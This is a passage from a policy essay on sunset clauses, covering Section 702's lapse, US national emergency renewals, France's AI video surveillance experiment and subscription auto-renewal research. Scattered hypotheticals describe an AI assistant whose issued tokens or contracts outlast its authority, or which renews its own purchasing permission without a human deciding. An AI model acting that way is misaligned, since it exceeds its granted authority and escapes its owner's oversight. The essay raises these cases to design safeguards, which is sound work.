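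2. The government can use that approval to send companies directives, which are binding instructions to help with the collection.
3. On 12 June the repeal took effect, and Section 702 no longer existed as a basis for new yearly approvals.
4. Under the transition clause, however, any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued stays in effect until its own expiry date.
5. The old rules continue to apply to those orders. The court still supervises the surveillance and can punish a company that refuses to cooperate, while companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

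The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the repeal. A company that refused to comply would risk a fine of $250,000 a day. It would also have a weak case, because the court ruled for the government on a similar question in 2008. The Protect America Act had expired that February, but the court held that a directive the government had issued beforehand was still valid.

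So a power can expire while the grants made under it survive. If its holder can make grants that last up to a year, some may stay in force for up to a year after the power expires. The holder also has an incentive to make new grants just before the deadline.

Suppose the café-equipment firm's owner lets the AI assistant buy supplies until the office manager returns in February. In January the assistant signs a twelve-month contract with a supplier. The permission lapses on time, but the firm has to keep paying until the following January. Access that an AI agent gives to other software can also outlast the agent's own permission, because the tokens it has issued may still work. The owner could prevent both by ruling that nothing the assistant sets up may outlast its own authority.

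But a hard stop would force agencies to drop overnight every investigation that relied on Section 702, and companies would have to work out within hours whether they were still allowed to help. The transition clause gives everyone time to prepare, but it also makes the lapse easy to misread. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, greeted the lapse with a post by McKinney (2026), *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, while the collection was continuing as before.

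After March 2027 the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Individual wiretap and search orders covered only 759 targets in 2023, compared with 268,590 under Section 702, far too few to replace the programme. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, therefore urged the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap, which would mean the president replacing a power that Congress had allowed to expire.

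Congress had not restored the power by early December 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress in November asking it to do so. Supporters hoped to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

### Whether deadlines suit security powers

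Lauenroth thinks they do, because an end date weakens the president's veto, much as state sunset laws weaken a governor's veto in Baugus and Bose's account. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto and take back a permanent power, but an expiring power ends if either chamber declines to renew it.

Lauenroth contrasts Section 702 with two laws that authorised military force and had no end date. Congress passed the first in 2001 against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and presidents have cited it nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen. The second, passed in 2002, authorised the Iraq war. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate never voted, so the law stayed in force. Lauenroth points out that if it had been due to expire that year, the same House majority could have ended it by refusing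 to renew it. But some of the 268 might have voted differently if they had known that their votes alone would end the authority.

Lauenroth's best evidence on Section 702 is that, before the 2024 renewal, the government declassified an unprecedented number of court opinions, internal rules and reviews of FBI searches because it had to persuade Congress to keep the power. Lauenroth also finds that Lawfare, a national security law site, published 27 articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2023, compared with 5 in 2018. This is weaker evidence, since the revelations about the FBI would have prompted articles anyway.

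Lauenroth also notes that the 2018 and 2024 renewals passed with slightly less than two-thirds of the vote, and infers that Congress might not have been able to impose the new privacy rules over a veto. But some members voted against renewal because they wanted stricter rules, and they might well have supported the new ones in a separate bill. The renewal votes therefore don't measure support for the new rules.

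Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance came in 2013, and Congress did not amend Section 702 until it renewed the provision more than four years later. Lauenroth concludes that the deadline forced Congress to act, but it could equally have given Congress an excuse to wait.

Critics worry most about powers that are too important to lose. According to McDaniel, the government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's office, in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), gives the figure as 63% of articles in 2025. An article may count even if most of its information came from elsewhere, so losing Section 702 would not necessarily remove 63% of the briefing. Still, a legislator who believes the power is indispensable will find it very hard to vote against renewal, whatever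 the FBI has done with it.

Lauenroth accepts that gridlock could shut down a critical power, but regards this as a normal risk of majority rule. The events of 2026 make that answer harder to accept, because the president's choice of one official ended months of progress toward a compromise. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told McDaniel that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could so easily avoid. The transition clause probably made the lapse more likely, since members could vote no without stopping the collection.

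Another objection, which Lauenroth attributes to the legal scholar Emily Berman, is that legislators grant more power when they think it is temporary. Lauenroth replies that Congress also went too far in the two military authorisations, which were permanent. This shows that Congress can overreach without an end date, but an end date could still make the overreach worse.

Deadlines can also lead to hurried renewal. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of Section 702, wanted Congress to renew it before the members elected in November took their seats. Himes expected that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations objected to renewing it through the defence bill, partly because they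 expected the new Congress to be more willing to add a warrant requirement (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

Congress had used the defence bill in the same way in December 2023, changing only the expiry date. This tactic is almost the reverse of bundled renewal, because it puts the power among unrelated matters, so a legislator can refuse it only by rejecting the whole defence bill.

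## US national emergencies, renewed each year by the president who holds the power

Congress had to vote to keep Section 702, but under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who has declared a national emergency can renew it alone by signing a notice each year. The Act also requires Congress to review every emergency twice a year, so default expiry and periodic review have applied to the same powers for half a century.

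### Three forgotten emergencies

Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to powers that Congress has written into other laws. In 1973 a Senate committee found about 470 provisions granting such powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). The most used today is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president freeze foreign property and block trade.

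The committee set out to study what would happen if Congress ended the only national emergency then known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that the committee then discovered three more, declared over a banking crisis, a postal strike and foreign trade. All four were standing grants of power to the president.

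The 1976 Act ended the old emergencies and set limits on new ones. An emergency now ends automatically after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The U.S. Code also requires that within six months of a declaration, and every six months after that, "each House of Congress shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

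### Twenty-five years without a review

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency in two consecutive six-month periods in 1979–80 and decided both times that a resolution to end it was not warranted. Its chair, Frank Church, had also led the committee that found the forgotten emergencies. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or any of its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency between November 1980 and October 2005. On a six-month schedule, Congress should have considered ending the Iran emergency alone about fifty times in those years.

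Congress now treats the six-monthly review as an opportunity to vote, not a duty. If no member introduces a resolution, the emergency simply continues.

The reviews also lost much of their force in 1983. The Act had originally let majorities in both chambers end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled that year that Congress could not overturn executive decisions this way. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. But the reviews had stopped more than two years before the ruling, so the veto can't fully explain why they stopped.

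The president's veto mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override. Under the original Act, the House's vote in February and the Senate's in March would have ended the emergency. Much the same happened that autumn.

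The House has also suspended the fast-track rules for reviewing an emergency. In June 2021 it suspended them for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar to end the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later Gosar introduced an identical resolution, and the House then suspended the fast-track rules for any resolution to end that emergency.

By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. In October 2005 Representative George Miller introduced another resolution, to end an emergency that suspended wage rules for federal construction contracts after Hurricane Katrina. President George W. Bush revoked the emergency fourteen days later, just before the committee's deadline for dealing with the resolution, so the prospect of a vote may have influenced him.

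### What the yearly deadline produces

The oldest emergency still in force is the one President Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979. Presidents have renewed it 47 times. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), the latest notice, is about 200 words long and justifies the renewal in one sentence, which says that "relations with Iran have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981. It does not describe how the government used the powers in the past year. It notes that a second Iran emergency, from 1995, is renewed separately each March.

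The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Its notes on each one give these totals:

| Status in June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| President renewed it within the past year | 44 |
| Less than a year old, so not yet due for renewal | 3 |
| No renewal or ending noted | 6 |
| A president ended it | 32 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
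| Nobody renewed it | 5 |

The number of national emergencies in force has kept growing even though every one of these grants has an expiry date. There were 34 in 2019, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*, and 41 when Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* counted them a few years later. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48 in March 2026.

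The powers within an emergency can grow too. The 1995 emergency over Iran began as a ban on certain dealings in the country's oil development, but six orders have expanded it since 2010. Each year the president renews all of these measures with a single notice that doesn't list them. An emergency can also continue after its powers shrink. In 2014 President Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency over Iraq but left the emergency in place, and presidents have kept renewing it, most recently in May 2026.

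Still, not all of these renewals can be routine. Of the 32 emergencies in the Brennan Center's list that presidents ended, ten ended on their anniversary or in the four days before it. Random timing would produce fewer than one on average. President Biden, for example, ended the Zimbabwe emergency two days before its 21st anniversary and the Burundi emergency four days before its sixth. A president might sometimes have decided earlier and waited for the date, and in at least two of the ten cases the president used the same order to declare a new emergency on the same subject. But the clustering is strong enough that the deadline probably prompted some real reconsideration.

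The five emergencies that nobody renewed are less impressive as evidence for sunset provisions. Carter had already revoked the prohibitions under one of them, a second Iran emergency from 1980. Obama had replaced another, on Russian uranium, a year before it expired. A third was about the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

New presidents have sometimes ended emergencies that their predecessors had just renewed. Trump renewed the border emergency on 15 January 2021, and Biden ended it five days later on taking office. Biden renewed an emergency over the West Bank on 14 January 2025, and Trump ended it six days later.

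The yearly expiry has worked better than the six-monthly review, but presidents mostly use it to drop powers they no longer want. A president deciding whether to renew an emergency has little reason to ask whether the presidency should have the power. Congress could consider that question, but under the current Act the emergency continues if Congress does nothing.

### Bills that would make Congress renew emergencies

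Several bills would change this by requiring Congress to approve an emergency. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which a Senate committee approved by 12 votes to 2 in 2019, according to POGO. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, describes it as inverting the existing arrangement, in which Congress needs veto-proof majorities to end an emergency. A House committee passed a version in September 2024, and Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, brought it back in August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would work like this:

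1. The president declares an emergency and specifies which legal powers the government will use. The emergency and the powers last for 30 days.
2. They then end unless Congress enacts a joint resolution approving them. Congress can approve some of the powers and leave out others.
3. An approved emergency lasts up to a year. To renew it, the president has to issue an order and report on what the government did during the year, and Congress has to approve it again.
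4. If Congress doesn't approve, the president can't declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that term.
5. When an emergency ends, unspent money that the president moved under it goes back to its original purpose, and contracts made under the emergency powers end as well.

The rule on contracts is nearly the opposite of the transition clause that kept Section 702 surveillance going. The rule would stop a president from using the last days of an emergency to make commitments that outlast it, but would also hurt a contractor who had already hired staff.

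Protect Democracy, which supports the bill, stresses that presidents would keep their flexibility in the immediate aftermath of a crisis. If an attack prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would not begin until it could meet. Rep. Chip Roy argues in his office's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed the danger of letting emergency authority continue indefinitely.

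As with Section 702, either chamber could end an emergency by not approving it. The House voted against the border emergency in 2019, so the emergency would have ended after 30 days unless the House had changed its mind.

Under the bill, Congress might let a necessary power lapse for unrelated reasons, as happened with Section 702 in June 2026. Thirty days is also long enough for a president to take irreversible actions. If the president's party controlled both chambers, members might approve emergencies out of loyalty, and the vote would then add little scrutiny.

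Workload is another problem, because approving all 44 of the past year's renewals would mean almost one a week, and Congress would probably start passing them in batches. The bill avoids most of this work by letting presidents continue to renew emergencies that rely only on IEEPA without Congress's approval. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) also excludes some of these emergencies from the congressional review it proposes.

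Two decent arguments support the exemption. Congress did not try to end any emergency under IEEPA until 2023, and it has often directed presidents to impose sanctions under that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Many renewals therefore probably reflect what Congress wanted. A foreign government might also hold out against sanctions if it expected them to lapse at the next deadlock in Washington.

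But the exemption would cover most of the emergencies now in force, perhaps including the one that the bill's sponsors complain about. In *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, 2026), Cohen says an emergency from the Carter administration "should not still be in effect". Carter declared the Iran emergency under IEEPA, so the president could probably renew it for a 48th time without Congress's approval.

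Representative Andy Biggs's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* would also end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Neither it nor the ARTICLE ONE Act had become law by early December 2026.

### Letting an AI system renew its own authority

Under both the National Emergencies Act and the bills to reform it, emergency powers expire by default, but the Act and the bills differ in who must act to renew them. Congress is the principal because it gave the president these powers, but under the current Act the president can extend them with a signature. A Texas agency, by contrast, can lobby for its own renewal but can't enact it.

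An AI system that can extend its own permissions is in the same position as the president. Programs that automatically refresh their own access tokens already work this way.

The café-equipment firm's assistant might renew its own purchasing permission without anyone intending it. The owner has let it answer routine emails, and if one asks whether the firm wants to extend the permission for another year, the assistant could easily treat it as routine and reply yes. The permission would have an expiry date and a written record of renewal, but no person at the firm would have decided to renew it.

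Letting the company that runs the assistant decide wouldn't solve the problem, because the company has a commercial interest in keeping the assistant busy. The office manager is a better choice but also benefits when the assistant does the ordering. Both are worth listening to, like the professionals who attend sunset hearings, but neither should be able to renew the permission.

The simplest safeguard is to require the owner, or someone the owner has chosen, to approve each renewal through a channel the assistant cannot operate. The assistant also shouldn't be able to change its own end dates or appoint the person who approves renewals. It could still prepare a report on the past year's purchases, much as the ARTICLE ONE Act would require of a president, but the owner should check that report against records the assistant didn't write, such as suppliers' invoices.

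The assistant could safely be allowed to give up permissions. Presidents have ended 32 emergencies themselves, and an assistant could likewise drop access it hasn't used for months. The owner would then have fewer permissions to review, but would still have to decide about the ones the assistant uses every day.

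## France's temporary permission for AI video surveillance

In May 2023, France allowed police forces and transport operators to monitor their security cameras with AI software at large events, and set an end date less than two years away. The permission lapsed on that date, but France restored it a year later, and it now runs to the end of 2030. It also covers many more places than it originally did, although the official evaluation did not establish whether the software was worth using.

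### What the 2023 law allowed

SNCF, France's national railway, has about 70,000 security cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen people to watch the footage, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Software can scan far more footage than people can and alert them to the few scenes that might matter. Some towns and transport operators were already using it before 2023, although it was unclear whether this was legal. In July 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, warned that such software changed the degree and nature of street surveillance, and that Parliament needed to legislate.

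Parliament temporarily permitted AI video surveillance in Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the Senate's law committee, sets out the terms. Software could analyse camera images in real time only to protect sports, leisure and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. This included the area around an event and the public transport serving it. A government decree then listed eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people lying on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding, people or vehicles entering a forbidden zone, and people or vehicles going the wrong way.

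The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. An alert from the software could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person. The interior ministry chose the software, and each deployment needed a permit from the prefect, the state's local representative. A permit lasted at most a month, though the prefect could renew it.

Both the permits and the experiment therefore expired by default. The monthly permits made prefects reconsider each deployment, and the end date of 31 March 2025 made Parliament reconsider the whole experiment.

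### How the evaluation worked

The law also required an evaluation, for which the government set up a committee under an independent chair, Christian Vigouroux, with members of parliament, outside experts and the services that were using the software. Those services knew most about how the software performed, but they also had an interest in keeping it, like the licensed professionals who attend US sunset hearings.

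Four services took part. The Paris police, SNCF and the Paris metro operator RATP tested software from Wintics, while the city of Cannes tested software from Videtics. None could choose which product to test. Together they used the software 47 times, at about 30 events and with roughly 800 cameras. The total cost was around €0.9 million.

The committee found it hard to measure how well the software worked. Suppose it raises ten alerts about abandoned bags in a station, and eight are correct. If passengers left forty bags that day, the software missed 32 of them, even though 80% of its alerts were right. Nobody would know about the missed bags unless a person had watched all the footage. Whether an alert was correct was also sometimes a matter of opinion, and the results depended heavily on how well technicians had set up each camera.

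The verdicts on the eight kinds of detection were very different:

| What the software looked for | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| People or vehicles in a forbidden zone | Broadly satisfactory |
| People or vehicles going the wrong way | Broadly satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd surges | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven |
| Weapons | Uneven, and tested only in Cannes |
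| Fires | Very unsatisfactory |
| People on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

Very few alerts led anyone to act. Dumont and de La Gontrie count one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, mostly because someone had entered a forbidden zone. Dividing the whole budget by those eight interventions gives more than €100,000 each. The two senators object to judging the software this way, because an alert can be useful even if an operator checks the screen and decides nothing is wrong. Their objection is reasonable, but counting such alerts as useful makes the software's value much harder to check.

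The committee called the software's practical value limited but real. It concluded that the experiment, as it stood, did not violate civil liberties in its design or use. The CNIL carried out nine inspections and told the senators that the services had generally kept to the permitted uses. The committee found one breach of procedure, when the Paris police published their permit for the start of the Olympics five days after they had begun using the software.

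### Too thin to keep and too thin to drop

Dumont and de La Gontrie reported to the Senate in February 2025, about six weeks before the experiment was due to end. They concluded that its results were too limited and patchy to justify either making it permanent or abandoning it, and recommended extending it.

They had good reasons to think the test had been a poor one. The services used the software for 29 days during the Olympics and Paralympics, and the other events rarely lasted more than two or three days. France had also filled the streets with police for the Games, and officers on the spot notice most problems without a camera. The software would probably be more useful on an ordinary Saturday with few officers around. The interior ministry had also chosen not to use drones or software that learns during use, although ruling out such software avoided some difficult questions about personal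 data.

The evaluation committee took no position on whether to extend the experiment, which it said was a political choice outside its remit. All four services that had used the software wanted to make the experiment permanent or at least continue it.

The senators treated an inconclusive result as a reason to continue. But the 2023 law set the permission to end unless Parliament acted, which suggests that supporters were supposed to show that the surveillance worked. If weak evidence is enough for renewal, the burden of proof shifts to opponents, as it did in US sunset reviews that lacked good information.

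This also gives anyone who runs a trial of their own authority a reason to prefer an inconclusive result to a bad one. The interior ministry ran the tests and wanted to keep the software, and poor testing gained it more time when a rigorous test might have ended the experiment. Nothing suggests that the ministry weakened the tests on purpose, and the tight schedule before the Games explains many of their flaws.

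The evaluation also made it reasonably clear that the software was bad at spotting fires and falls. Parliament could have let those uses lapse while extending the rest. That would have required a separate decision on each kind of detection, but the debate was mostly about the whole scheme.

### A year without the permission

Parliament tried to extend the experiment to 2027 by adding a provision to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law, struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the bill as first introduced. The original permission had already expired on 31 March.

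The Council decided on procedural grounds and did not rule on whether AI surveillance was acceptable. But the rule it applied is useful for expiring grants, because it makes it harder to renew a power in an unrelated bill, as the US Congress did with Section 702 in December 2023.

The lapse caused little disruption because the cameras have their own authorisations, so operators could keep watching the screens as they had before 2023. With the cameras still running, though, a passer-by would have found it hard to tell whether the software had stopped. An end date for AI software therefore works only if somebody checks that it has been switched off. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical account by a French digital rights group, complains that many supermarkets still install software that analyses shoppers' movements, although the CNIL and France's highest administrative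 court have found it illegal.

Parliament restored the permission nearly a year after it lapsed, in the law of 20 March 2026 on the organisation of the 2030 Winter Olympics. The new end date was 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. If the permission was meant for the Games, Parliament would have to renew it again before the software could be used there.

### The extension to 2030

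By 20 May 2026, two months after the revival, the Senate was debating a government security bill with an article that would extend and widen the experiment. The bill, known as Ripost, also covered fireworks aimed at police, illegal raves, dangerous driving and the sale of laughing gas.

A joint committee of the two chambers agreed on a final text on 20 July, and the National Assembly held its last debate the following evening. In his opening speech, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, gave the video experiment two sentences, in which he called the software indispensable and said that the experiment should last longer and cover more (Assemblée nationale, *2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026*, 2026). Both chambers had already debated the bill earlier in the year.

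Parliament adopted the bill that month. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). One would have let police officers use pseudonyms, and the Council found its scope too vague, as Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reports. The video provision survived and is now Article 50 of the law.

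The final text, printed in an annex to the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026), goes well beyond a new date:

| | Law of May 2023 | Ripost law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events | Sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk | Any event at particular risk because of its size or the circumstances |
| Other places | Transport and surroundings linked to an event | Also public buildings and places that the interior minister lists as especially exposed |
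| Longest permit for an event | One month, renewable | One month, renewable |
| Longest permit for a listed place | None available | Three months, renewable, if the risk is exceptional, or as long as the camera system's own authorisation if the risk is permanent |

The change to the permits may matter more than the new end date. La Quadrature du Net objects that the police can now get three-month permits and renew them indefinitely, but the law is even looser for places at permanent risk. There, a permit can last as long as the authorisation for the security cameras, which is normally five years. If a prefect gives a large station a permit soon after its cameras are authorised, the permit could last until the experiment ends in 2030. The police would have to suspend the software if the conditions for the permit no longer applied, but no monthly deadline would require anyone to check.

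Parliament also left the list of places to the interior minister, who is in charge of the police. The minister had not published it by early September 2026, and La Quadrature du Net thinks it could affect every town in France. The group notes that officials have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards show and football matches. The concern about Swift's concerts has some basis, since organisers cancelled three in Vienna in August 2024 after police uncovered a planned attack, but almost any crowded place could qualify on similar grounds.

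### The arguments for and against

Supporters mostly argue that the police need modern tools. Laetitia Saint-Paul, a National Assembly member whose party backed the bill, said the state could not deprive itself of technology when violent groups can organise instantly on social media. SNCF's figures are a stronger argument, because a few dozen people can't watch 70,000 cameras. Software that reliably spotted someone on the tracks would be worth having even if it were useless at detecting fires.

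The committee's verdict on civil liberties, which supporters can also cite, was about a scheme for temporary events, with monthly permits and a close end date. It doesn't apply to a station where the software might run every day for four years, because the short duration was one of the things that limited the intrusion.

The Green deputy Pouria Amirshahi argued that extending the scheme to new events, buildings and public places meant it was no longer an experiment and would become an ordinary police tool. He said the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, had found the software's usefulness very uneven. He also worried that the software might flag the behaviour of people who spend a lot of time in public places, such as the homeless, as abnormal. Sacha Houlié, a Socialist, said the software's mistakes included taking car headlights for fires and homeless people for abandoned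 parcels.

These mistakes would matter less if an operator corrected them within seconds, as the law intends, than if operators got used to trusting the alerts or police repeatedly checked on the same people.

La Quadrature du Net mainly objects to what it calls a strategy of small steps. It argues that the government introduced the software as an experiment for one Olympics, renewed it for another and then widened its use, and that this prevented a proper public debate about whether France wanted it at all. In this case, delegation to AI accumulated through legislation. Each step was fairly modest compared with the one before, but a bill in 2023 proposing AI surveillance of permanent sites until 2030 would probably have faced much more resistance.

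Opponents also see a wider habit of making temporary restrictions permanent. Amirshahi recalled warning in 2015 that France's emergency police powers would end up in ordinary law. He said this later happened with a counter-terrorism law and its measures for monitoring individuals. Émeline K/Bidi, from the left-wing GDR group, told the Assembly that the Conseil d'État had warned about restrictions on liberty that governments justify by urgency and then make permanent without an evaluation or a debate.

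Parliament renewed the permission as part of a broad bill, which made it difficult to oppose. Paul Molac, a centrist, complained about another extension of AI surveillance and said that this and other measures had led several members of his group to withhold their support. But the group also wanted the bill's provisions on raves and laughing gas, and most of its members planned to vote for it. The rule against unrelated additions had stopped the extension in 2025, but it gives little protection when the government writes a bill that covers many subjects from the start.

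### Renewing after an inconclusive trial

Parliament extended the permission to 2030 four months after reviving it and seventeen months before it was due to end, so it had very little new evidence to consider. A longer trial is sometimes the right response to an unclear result, and if the software had few chances to detect a crowd surge in 2024, more time would give it more. But Parliament could have waited until the autumn of 2027 and looked at more than a year of results before deciding.

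The Ripost bill set more careful terms for two other experiments, one with cameras on motorway maintenance vehicles and the other with body cameras for private security guards. It called for an evaluation of each at least six months before the end date. This gives Parliament time to read the results before deciding whether to renew the experiment, as long as it waits for them.

Parliament also didn't say what would count as failure. Its changes to the video experiment set no minimum share of correct alerts and no minimum number of useful interventions. Without such a standard, the next evaluation could easily produce the same mix of good, bad and uncertain results, and the same argument for another extension.

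Widening the scheme could have improved the evidence. A railway station on a normal weekday is a better test than the Olympics, because it has fewer police and the software can run for months. A handful of stations would have been enough, preferably compared with similar stations without the software. But the law does not limit how many places the minister can list. If the software turns out to be poor, the police will by then have installed it in many more places and built their routines around it, making it harder to remove.

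The owner of the café-equipment firm could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the owner lets the assistant screen job applications for a three-month trial, and the firm has only one vacancy in that time. The new employee seems fine, but nobody knows who the assistant rejected. The owner might extend the trial for a year and add freelancers and suppliers to test the assistant on more cases. It would be better to extend the trial for two more vacancies on the same terms and have the office manager read a sample of the rejected applications. The owner should also decide in advance how many good candidates the assistant can wrongly reject before its permission ends. Screening suppliers would be a new grant with its own reason and end date, and it could wait for the results of the extended trial.

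## What people do when a grant lapses or renews by default

France's Parliament renewed its AI surveillance permission after an inconclusive trial, but nobody knows what it would have done if the permission had no end date. Subscriptions allow that comparison, because a seller can offer similar people the same product with or without automatic renewal and see what they do. A subscription that renews automatically is a standing grant, since the customer lets the seller charge their card every month until they cancel, while one that stops unless the customer renews it is an expiring grant.

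### A newspaper that tried both

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) compares subscription trials that renew by default with trials that lapse by default, using an experiment at a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, 1,389,869 readers who reached its paywall saw a randomly chosen trial offer. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Some became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled by phone, letter, email or contact form. The others ended unless the reader clicked to continue. After the trial, everyone faced the same prices, which rose to €34.99 a month after two cheaper months.

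Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, but the two kinds of offer had very different effects:

| | Auto-renewing offers, compared with those that ended |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Share of days on subscription, first months after the trial | 20–38% higher |
| Share of days on subscription, after a year | Lower |
| Readers who subscribed at any time in the study | 23% fewer |

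Automatic renewal deterred many readers from signing up, and those who accepted it were slow to cancel. Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who would rather cancel has an 85% chance of not doing so in any given month. At that rate, 38% of unwilling subscribers would still be paying after six months and 14% after a year.

Many people whose subscriptions renewed automatically got little for their money. Among those who took the two-week trial for €0.99, about half of the auto-renewed subscribers didn't visit the newspaper's website in the two weeks after the trial, compared with only 9% of those who had chosen to renew. The groups were small, at 85 and 75 people, but the gap is very large.

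Most people who forget to cancel things seem to know that they do. Miller and colleagues estimate that nearly half of readers are prone to this inaction, and that more than 80% of them expect it and allow for it. The shares depend on a model of how readers decide, but the 35% drop in sign-ups is direct evidence that many readers expected the problem. The offer also seems to have annoyed some keen readers, who stayed away long after the trial, when the newspaper was offering everyone the same terms.

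Owners don't get a monthly bill for an AI assistant's permissions, so they may be even slower to withdraw a forgotten one than these subscribers were to cancel. A forgotten permission can also do more harm than an unread newspaper subscription, which only wastes money, because an assistant that still has permission to make purchases keeps placing orders.

The readers' caution may not carry over to AI, though. They could turn down an auto-renewing trial and read something else, but someone who refuses an AI agent a standing permission may have to approve every action individually. That gives them a strong reason to grant the permission even if they know they will forget about it.

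### When the payment card changes

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied existing subscribers to ten large US services. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the customer usually has to give the seller the new details or the subscription stops. The replacement briefly turns a standing grant into an expiring one, at a time unrelated to how much the customer likes the service.

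The study covered about 635,000 subscriptions. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. The drop is probably sharper than that, because the data don't show the exact month of replacement and the 8 points are an average over two months.

Some of these people had probably wanted to cancel for a while, and others may have meant to enter their new card but never did. About 20% of accounts that dropped a service for at least two months came back within the 25 months of the study, although that figure covers all cancellations and some people may have just wanted a break.

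Einav and colleagues then estimated how much inertia adds to sellers' revenue. In their first model, subscribers consider whether to keep a subscription in only about 18% of months on average. This raises revenue by an average of 87% over what sellers would earn if subscribers reconsidered every month. The increase ranges from 14% for one service to 230% for another, whose subscribers stayed for 14 months on average when they would otherwise have left after four. In a second model, subscribers stay because cancelling takes effort, not because they forget, and the average increase is 120%.

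Both models take the people who signed up as given, so they leave out everyone who didn't sign up because of automatic renewal. The newspaper experiment suggests that this omission matters a lot. Automatic renewal there brought in only about 2.5 cents more per reader, on an average of 29 cents, and by month 16 the difference could have been due to chance.

If sellers had to get an active renewal every six months, they would lose 45% of the extra revenue in the first model, but would still earn roughly 48% more than they would from fully attentive customers. The second model gives a similar reduction. Two expiry dates a year would therefore help considerably, but people would still pay for many months they didn't want.

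The estimate is probably too hopeful for AI permissions. It depends on people thinking properly each time they renew, which is plausible when they must find a card and type in its number, but clicking "renew" takes much less thought. Einav and colleagues also included only accounts whose card was replaced once during the study period, so their data can't show whether people still pay attention at the fifth renewal. The record of US sunset reviews suggests they might not.

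Some customers had several of the ten subscriptions on the same card, so all of them came up for renewal at once when the card was replaced. Einav and colleagues found that cancellations were no more likely to coincide in replacement months than in other months, which suggests that renewing everything at once didn't lead people to review their total spending. Each seller asks for the new card separately, so the customer never sees a single list. Giving all of an AI assistant's permissions the same end date may therefore achieve little unless the owner also sees them on one page.

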